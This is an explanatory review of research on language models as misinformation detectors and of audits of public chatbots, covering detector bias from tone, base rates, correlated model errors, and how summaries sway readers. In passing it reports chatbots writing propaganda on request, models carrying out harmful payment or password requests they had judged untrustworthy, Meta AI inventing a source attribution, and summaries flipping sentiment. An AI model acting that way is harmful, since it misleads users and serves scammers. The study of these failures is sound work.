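Wojtczak and colleagues compared how models and people judged individual posts from X. They recruited 25 students, who each answered questions about 60 posts and rated their confidence. The researchers chose 18 of the students for the final panel, partly because their answers agreed with fact-checkers' labels and with the majority. This selection probably exaggerates both the panel's accuracy at spotting misinformation and how often its members agreed with one another.

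The paper describes 88% of the posts as misinformation, but the published results for all four models fit a test of 61 posts, 44 of which (72%) were misinformation. A program that labelled all 61 posts misinformation would have scored 72.1%, higher than the panel's 70.1%. GPT-4 Turbo's best result, with instructions to reason step by step, was also 72.1%, though the paper's abstract gives 67.2% for this method. Without those instructions or any examples, GPT-4 Turbo scored 65.6%, a difference of only four posts.

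Fact-checkers had not answered the other questions, so the panel's answers served as the standard. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo matched the panel and how strongly the models' confidence correlated with their accuracy.

| Subject of the questions | Matched the panel | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, shares and other engagement | 63.4% | 0.65 |
| Accuracy, logic and credibility of the content | 41.4% | 0.72 |
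| Emotional reactions | 24.0% | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Intent and how readers would take the post | 23.8% | 0.33 (not significant) |

Confidence best predicted whether an answer was right on questions about a post's content, but the model still disagreed with the panel on most of those questions. A confident answer was therefore more likely to be right than an unconfident one, but not necessarily reliable. On intent and emotion, the models were sometimes confident and wrong. The reported significance levels suggest that each correlation is based on only about 20 observations, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

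When the model and the annotators disagree about intent, the model is not always wrong, since nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they meant. Other disagreements are easier to judge. One post promoted raw vegetable juice as a treatment for serious illness. The annotators generally called it misinformation, but the model treated it as a personal story and did not flag it. If a detector sends posts to human reviewers only when the model is unsure, a post like this might never reach them.

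## How a shift in ratings changes a detector's errors

How often a shift in a model's rating changes what happens to a post depends on how well the detector separates true posts from false ones, where the platform sets its threshold, and how many posts are false. The experiments on wording and sources rarely measured all three, so the worked example below is theoretical. It calculates the effects of shifts of a given size under simple assumptions.

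### A detector with one threshold

Signal detection theory comes from psychologists' research on how people make perceptual decisions under uncertainty. It distinguishes between a judge's ability to tell two kinds of thing apart and the judge's readiness to give one answer rather than the other.

Suppose a detector gives every post a score, and a higher score means that the post is more likely to be false. True posts receive a range of scores, most of them near an average, and so do false posts. The two ranges overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread):

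d′ = (average for false posts − average for true posts) / standard deviation

In the example, both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. True posts average 0 and false posts average 1, so d′ is 1. The platform flags every post that scores above 0.5, midway between the averages. It then flags 69% of false posts and 31% of true ones.

This detector would score a random false post above a random true one 76% of the time, which is plausible for a weak detector. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the credibility of official guidance and of narratives that other models had generated, and the corresponding figures were 67% to 76%. However, an audit of 150 of the narratives found none that was verifiably false, so the task was not quite misinformation detection. The models they tested on fact-checked claims separated true from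 false much more clearly.

Equal spreads are a simplification. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and used the probability each model gave its own answer as the score. In every condition, the scores for correct answers were more spread out than those for wrong ones. If the scores for false posts in the example had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same threshold would catch 63% of them instead of 69%.

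### Adding a shift for tone

Suppose that emotional wording adds 0.7 to a post's score and calm wording subtracts 0.45, whether or not the post is true. These shifts are illustrative and do not come from any detector. Zhou and Zhang measured headline effects of similar numerical size, but in points on a five-point severity scale rather than in standard deviations of a detector's scores.

| Wording | True posts flagged | False posts caught |
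|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 69% |
| Emotional | 58% | 88% |
| Calm | 17% | 52% |

The detector now flags more than half of emotional but true posts and passes almost half of calmly worded false ones. It flags emotional true posts more often than calm false ones.

### Precision and base rates

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are false. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all posts that are false:

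precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the base rate, H is the share of false posts that the detector catches, and F is the share of true posts that it flags by mistake.

Among 1,000 neutral posts, 100 of them false, the detector would flag 69 of the false posts and 278 of the 900 true ones, a precision of 69/347, or about 20%. If the true posts were all emotional and the false ones stayed neutral, it would still flag 69 false posts but also 521 true ones, and precision would fall to about 12%. If the true posts were all emotional and the false ones all calm, precision would be about 9%.

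Real base rates vary widely. Professional fact-checkers labelled samples of posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). The next table applies the example's error rates to three of the platforms.

| Share of posts that are false | Precision, all posts neutral | Precision, all true posts emotional |
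|---|---|---|
| 25% (TikTok) | 43% | 28% |
| 15% (Facebook) | 28% | 17% |
| 10% (the example) | 20% | 12% |
| 1% (LinkedIn) | 2% | 1% |

These base rates come from posts on subjects that attract misinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine, and the samples favoured widely viewed posts. The share of false posts across a whole platform is probably smaller, so a detector run on every post would have lower precision.

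### How overall accuracy hides the problem

If 100 of 1,000 posts are false, a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate, compared with 69% for the detector. A test set with equal numbers of true and false posts avoids this problem but can still hide a bias. Suppose an operator tests the detector on 1,000 posts, 250 in each of the groups below.

| Group | Errors without the tone shifts | Errors with them |
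|---|---|---|
| Emotional, true | 77 | 145 |
| Calm, true | 77 | 43 |
| Emotional, false | 77 | 29 |
| Calm, false | 77 | 120 |
| All posts | 309 | 336 |

Overall accuracy falls only from 69% to 66%, because the shifts prevent errors in two groups and cause them in the other two. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy might dismiss the change as noise, even though false alarms on emotional true posts would nearly double.

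The same thing can happen with topics, languages or kinds of author. In Lai's test, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly rejected 15.4% of 1,800 genuine articles. That is about double its rate for hard news, and it is close to its rate for entertainment only because most of the articles were entertainment. If 90% of the articles had been hard news, the same error rates for each topic would have given an overall rate of 8.4%, but the model would still have rejected entertainment stories just as often.

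### Why moving the threshold does not repair it

If a detector scores every post too high by the same amount, the operator can correct it by raising the threshold. A shift that affects some posts more than others changes their order, which no single threshold can correct. In the example, a random calm false post scores above a random emotional true one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

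| Threshold | Emotional true posts flagged | Calm false posts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (original) | 58% | 52% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 69% |

Raising the threshold to 1.2 returns false alarms on emotional posts to 31%, but the detector then misses three quarters of calm falsehoods. Lowering it to 0.05 restores the original error rates on calm posts but increases false alarms on emotional ones. Using 1.2 for emotional posts and 0.05 for calm ones would restore the original error rates in both groups. However, the operator would need to know the size of each shift and classify tone reliably, and real posts do not fall neatly into two groups.

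Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a case of reversed order in a related task, detecting AI-written German texts. After Qwen3 8B was trained to be an assistant, its d′ on newspaper articles was about −1, meaning that it tended to give human texts higher scores for being AI-written than AI-written ones. Laubrock points out that a general tendency to answer "human" could not produce this, since it would shift all the scores equally.

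Changing the prompt often amounts to moving the threshold. Kanaan and colleagues added warnings, examples of misleading text or an unrelated message before the credibility question. On Llama-3.1-8B, several of these additions, including the unrelated message, moved the threshold by about 0.3 standard deviations and left discrimination almost unchanged. An equal move towards suspicion in the worked example would catch 79% of neutral false posts instead of 69%, but would also flag 42% of neutral true posts instead of 31%. On Gemma-2-27B, however, a plain warning improved discrimination, and one set of generated examples worsened it even though ratings of the generated texts fell.

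An operator also cannot set the threshold precisely by telling the model how common false posts are. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. If a model treats the stated share as its starting point, moving from 20% to 80% should multiply its odds of answering "AI" by 16, because the stated odds rise from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1. All six models reacted too weakly before assistant training, and five of them reacted too strongly afterwards, by an amount that also depended on how the share was worded. It is safer to keep the model's scores and use labelled posts to choose the threshold outside the prompt.

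### Shared errors and voting

A platform might instead ask several models and follow the majority. Suppose three models each err on 20% of posts, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two models err or if all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three models each err on 20% of posts and their errors are independent, a majority vote would cut the error rate to about 10%. But if all three err on the same posts, the majority also errs on 20%, and the platform pays for two extra models without improving accuracy.

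Real models fall between these extremes, often closer to the second. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

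Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what such overlap costs. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. It was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli counted any disagreement with the majority of 100 human annotators as an error, so some shared "errors" may come from sentences on which people were divided.

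Other tests gave similar results. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Agreement is more informative when models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models never agreed on a wrong answer across 530 maths problems, and did so on at most six of 198 science questions. The grading had wrongly marked two of those six as errors.

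*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 real claims with a fixed set of evidence. One small model reached the right verdict on 186. Taking the majority verdict from five readings of the evidence in different orders raised this to 196, but repeated readings cannot remove a systematic bias. The researchers also had some models propose quotations as evidence and another model audit them. Choosing an auditor from a different model family did not make this procedure's errors more independent of the original model's errors.

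Voting can worsen a shared bias. Each detector in the worked example flags 58% of emotional true posts and 31% of neutral true posts. If three such detectors voted, and their errors were independent within each group, the majority would flag 62% of the emotional posts and 23% of the neutral ones, so the gap between the groups would grow. A vote among the four models that all marked down statements under a Chinese byline would also have kept the penalty.

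### When writers know the bias

Suppose that at first every false post in the worked example is emotional and every true one is calm. The effect of tone on the ratings then helps the detector, which catches 88% of false posts and flags only 17% of true ones. This is better than it would do without the bias. Once the people who write false posts learn to write calmly, the detector catches 52% of false posts.

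The same reasoning applies to any irrelevant feature that lowers a detector's score, such as a trusted-looking source or the format of a news report. Lai cites earlier research in which rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets reduced detectors' scores by up to 38%. Training a detector to resist one disguise may not protect it against others. Tahmasebi and colleagues found that a detector trained to resist imitations of publishers' styles still became less accurate when the tone changed. Keeping the detector's instructions secret offers limited protection, since a writer who can post several versions may learn what evades the detector by seeing which ones stay up.

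### What an operator would need to measure

To estimate these effects for a particular detector, its operator would need:

- the base rate in a random sample of the posts that the detector will actually judge, with labels from people who do not see its scores
- the share of false posts caught and of true posts flagged, separately for each important topic, language, style and kind of source. With 100 true posts in a group and a false-alarm rate near 30%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so small groups need larger samples.
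- a sample of posts that the detector let through, because complaints and appeals mostly reveal false alarms and rarely reveal misses
- the size of each shift, from paired versions of real true and false posts, in standard deviations of the detector's own scores, with some posts sent twice unchanged as a baseline
- for a panel of models, how often they are wrong together in each group, and whether the panel beats its best member
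- the final action as well as the rating. Kanaan and colleagues asked five models to act on false notices, such as requests for payments or passwords, and the models carried out 27% to 99% of the harmful requests that they had themselves rated as untrustworthy.

The operator would have to repeat these measurements whenever the model, the prompt or the behaviour of the people writing the posts changes.

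## Tests of public chatbots and of the people who read their answers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a model and wrote the whole prompt themselves. A public chatbot is a larger system. The company adds hidden instructions to the user's question, the system may search the web, and the model, instructions and search tool can all change from week to week. In an audit, auditors send questions to this whole system, as a member of the public would, and score the answers.

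Audits are therefore a better guide to what users see, but they seldom show why a chatbot repeats a false story. The model may have judged good evidence badly, or its search may have found only pages that repeat the story.

### False stories from China, Iran and Russia

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online and rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one that assumed the story was true, such as "why did this happen?"

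In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions, in English, to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They also entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and collected the ordinary links along with any AI summary. (Yandex rarely produced a summary, so NPR analysed only its links.)

NPR asked three questions about each AI answer:

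- Did it begin with a correct yes or no, or, for a leading question, by challenging the premise?
- Did it accurately analyse the claim or its source at any point?
- Did it end with the right conclusion?

An answer counted as a debunk if it got three yeses, a complete failure if it got three noes, and "muddled" if it got any mixture. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically.

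The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. In one test, the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery. Russia had shelled it in June, and Kremlin-aligned outlets had blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots corrected the premise.

Complete failures were also less common among the chatbots' answers than among the search engines' pages of links. This comparison is lenient to both. A page with nine misleading links and one sound one would not count as a complete failure, although many readers might never reach the sound one. A muddled answer would not count either, but it could still mislead. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received treatment in France stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no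 official confirmation.

AI summaries did worse than chatbots. The summaries debunked the stories in most cases, but failed completely more often than the links below them. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The result for Bing is the least certain, because it produced summaries for fewer than half of the questions, which gave fewer than 15 answers compared with Google's 27. Bing may also have happened to answer the harder questions.

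The test doesn't show why summaries did worse. The companies might use smaller models for them, allow less time for searching, or require shorter answers with no room for doubts about a source. Finding out would require changing these one at a time, which only the companies can do.

State-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded, which may help explain the failures. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that research agents often accept false documents in their search results. But Claude may have had little else to cite if reliable outlets had not covered a story. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

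Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. The first point is fair as far as frequency goes, since 15 pieces of propaganda cannot show how often ordinary users meet a false answer. The test does show what happens when a user asks about such a story. It can no longer be repeated exactly, because Google has updated some of its answers and Bing no longer summarises the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft.

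### Why other audits look worse

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published a less favourable analysis in the same month, which found that several models gave misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels.

The choice and timing of the claims probably explain part of the contrast. Full Fact asked about fake content and false claims both before and after it had written about them. The early questions may have been harder because the models may have had no published fact check to find. NewsGuard had already written a report on each of its 15 stories, some of which were about seven months old. But the models also made errors after Full Fact's articles had appeared, so timing does not explain the whole contrast.

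Scoring matters at least as much, because the same answers can produce different failure rates depending on what counts as a failure. NPR judged the main point of each answer and did not check every sentence. DW reported that when 22 public broadcasters assessed four AI assistants, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, but only 20% had major factual errors. The gap is even wider in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), where 90% of the four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error.

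Full Fact itself got a more favourable result with different questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. No model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. The common errors were giving outdated figures as current and describing a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A test built around viral falsehoods would miss these errors, which could matter more to somebody applying for a benefit.

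### Neutral, leading and malicious questions

NewsGuard has audited chatbots since 2024, at first monthly and now quarterly. It takes ten false claims that are spreading online and gives each chatbot three prompts about each claim. The innocent prompt is a question about whether the claim is true, the leading prompt is a question about why or how the claimed event happened, and the malign prompt is a request for something like a script that presents the claim as fact. An audit of 11 chatbots therefore produces 330 answers.

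Chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025). The rate was just over 28% in the January 2026 edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2026).

These figures are a rough guide to whether chatbots are improving. The claims come from current news, so one audit may be harder than the next. Each chatbot's score also rests on only 30 answers. If those answers were independent, a score of 35% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The real margin is probably larger, because three prompts are about the same claim and their answers are not independent.

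The malign prompt also differs from the other two because it tests whether a model will comply with a request to write a script based on a false claim. A model that does so may still say the claim is false if asked. The innocent and leading prompts are the useful comparison for studying framing, because both come from someone who wants an answer.

A NewsGuard test of voice assistants shows how much malign prompts can contribute to an overall score. ChatGPT's voice mode repeated false claims in 13 of 60 answers and Gemini's in 14 of 60, while Amazon's Alexa+ never did. On malign prompts alone, ChatGPT repeated them 50% of the time and Gemini 45%. If each type of prompt made up a third of the total, the failures divide as follows.

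| Voice assistant | Malign prompts | Innocent and leading prompts together |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 40 (8%) |
| Gemini | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |

These totals also limit the possible effect of the leading questions. If every remaining failure came from a leading question, ChatGPT would have failed on 15% of those and Gemini on 25%, with no failures on the innocent ones. The true gaps were probably smaller. Both chatbots failed much less often when a question assumed that a false claim was true than when a prompt asked outright for propaganda.

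Other chatbots may be more sensitive to how a prompt is worded. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* describes a NewsGuard audit that tested Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, on ten false claims about the Iran war. Le Chat did much worse on leading and malicious prompts than on neutral ones.

### Questions with one false detail

Propaganda stories are often so well known that a search can find a rebuttal. But users also make small mistakes that no fact-checker has written about, such as crediting a quotation to the wrong official. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit that included such mistakes.

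On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News reports in six regional services. They put 2,100 questions to six chatbots. The best three answered more than 93% correctly, often within hours of the event. Over four days, they also altered questions from the US and Canada service so that each contained one false detail. A chatbot could succeed by rejecting the false premise or by finding the true facts.

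In one part of its audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four chatbots on questions that contained a false detail. Their accuracy ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4, compared with 88% to 96% on questions without one. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time.

Noticing the false detail did not guarantee a correct answer, as the results for three of the chatbots show.

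| Chatbot | Flagged the false detail | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |

Grok ranked last of these three chatbots at spotting false premises but first for its answers. Its searches often led it to the right facts even when it had not recognised the mistake.

The fall in accuracy is much larger than most framing effects in laboratory tests, but it is not purely a framing effect, because the false detail also changes the information in the question. The false detail may also disrupt the search. On the ordinary questions, more than 70% of errors occurred because the chatbot found no suitable source or answered from a page about something similar. A wrong name in the query could cause this kind of error before the model evaluates any information. Repeating the test with the correct BBC article already in the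 prompt would show how much of the fall comes from the model itself.

The multiple-choice format probably affected the scores too. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when chatbots had to answer valid questions in their own words. In conversation, though, a chatbot can correct the user at length without having to choose an option.

### Home countries and languages

In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions on subjects sensitive to Beijing, so the difference is weak evidence that they treat more pro-China falsehoods as true.

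NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The researchers think government control of the media has influenced the models' answers in Chinese, and they found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. NPR and NewsGuard asked their questions only in English, so their results may not hold for other languages.

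In *Do language models favor their home countries?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues tested directly for favouritism. In March 2025, they asked models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They sent the questions through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that programmers use, so they tested the models and not the public chatbots.

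The evidence for home favouritism was mixed. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, and higher still in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. But it rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and of the places surveyed, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. The French model, Mistral, did not rate Macron higher than its competitors did. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very highly, although Elon Musk, who ran the company that made it, had criticised him.

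The researchers then tested whether a model assigned a favourable view of a leader is more likely to agree with falsehoods about him. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek a score for how favourably to view a leader and asked how far they agreed with false or misleading statements about him. Some statements glorified the leader, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin rides bears, and others attacked him, such as the claim that Xi Jinping was under house arrest during a coup.

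Agreement with the flattering statements rose steadily with the assigned score in both models. Agreement with the attacks usually fell as the score rose, but the effect was weak in GPT-4o and close to zero in DeepSeek for statements about Xi and Macron. Chang and colleagues suggest that safeguards against abusive content make models reject attacks regardless of the score, which would make flattery the more effective propaganda.

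This does not show that models accept flattering falsehoods about their own countries. The prompt told the model how much to like each leader, so a model that agreed with praise for a leader it was told to admire may only have been playing a role. The same doubt applies to Huang and colleagues' study, which told a model that it had low self-esteem. Each leader also had only one flattering and one hostile statement, and some statements mix opinion with fact, such as the claim that Zelenskyy is "the hero of our time" and leads combat missions. A more direct test would leave out the assigned scores and use many matched falsehoods to compare how often each model accepts those about its own country and those about others.

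### What a summary does to a reader's decision

A false or slanted answer does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. Stanford HAI notes that about half of US adults who get news from chatbots say they have come across information they thought was inaccurate, and about a third have struggled to tell what was true. Such surveys miss the errors that readers didn't notice, so researchers also run experiments in which they know what the model changed.

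In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) first examined the summaries that the models wrote. Averaged across models, the summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases, for example by turning a negative review into a positive one, and gave too much weight to the beginning of the text in 10.12%. This emphasis on the beginning is harder to call a bias when the text is a news article, because journalists usually put the most important facts first, whereas the main complaint in a product review may well come at the end.

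The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The gap is 32 percentage points, so summary readers were about 62% more likely to say they would buy, although the university and the paper both describe them as 32% more likely to buy.

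The researchers deliberately chose examples in which the sentiment had changed drastically, so that gap doesn't show the effect of a typical summary. If every summary that changed the sentiment moved readers by 32 points in the same direction and the rest had no effect, the average effect across all summaries would be about 8 points. The real average is probably smaller, since many changes would be milder and some would make a product sound worse. Still, a shop that shows thousands of customers the same distorted summary could affect many decisions.

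None of this involved misinformation in the usual sense, since a summary can leave out a reviewer's complaints without making a false statement. A chatbot could likewise leave out the caveats when it condenses a cautious fact check into two positive sentences.

The models also hallucinated, or made up information, on 60.33% of questions about news from after their training data ended. The chatbots in NPR's test did much better, but this is little evidence of progress, because those chatbots could search the web and the models here were mostly small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.2-3B.

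Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies on three families of models. Some worked for one model and one task, but none worked for every model and task, and some made the models less reliable in other ways.

### Fact checks, friendly answers and the verify button

An accurate model may still fail to help readers. In a 2024 experiment, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people political headlines, some with fact checks from an early version of ChatGPT (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, *PNAS*). The model correctly identified about 90% of the false headlines, but its fact checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact checks written by humans did.

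The fact checks did harm in two situations. People believed a true headline less when ChatGPT wrongly called it false, and they believed a false headline more when ChatGPT was unsure about it. A newer model with web search might make fewer of these mistakes, but the second result concerns how people interpret stated uncertainty. They may take "unsure" to mean "possibly true", even when the headline seemed doubtful at first.

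The tone of an answer can also affect how much people trust it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people, who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and received a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One answer presented ginger as potentially more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who got the more conversational version found the information more credible.

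This resembles the source effects in models. It also matters commercially, because companies have good reason to make their chatbots pleasant to talk to.

Liao and Sundar also varied how people were prompted to check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning of possible errors, some had a verification button they could ignore, some had to click the button before continuing, and some had neither. The icon did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who could ignore it clicked it.

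People who choose to verify an answer may already doubt it, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate the button's effect. The compulsory version avoids this problem if the researchers compare everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button. But because every answer was false, the experiment cannot show whether the button makes people better judges or only more suspicious.

A real chatbot's verification tool would also have to be reliable. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, the researchers knew which information was false. Users of a public product usually have only the links beneath the answer, and these do not always support it. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the pages the summaries cited. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small share were fabricated.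 Readers who clicked through would have to search further to tell which claims were fabricated.
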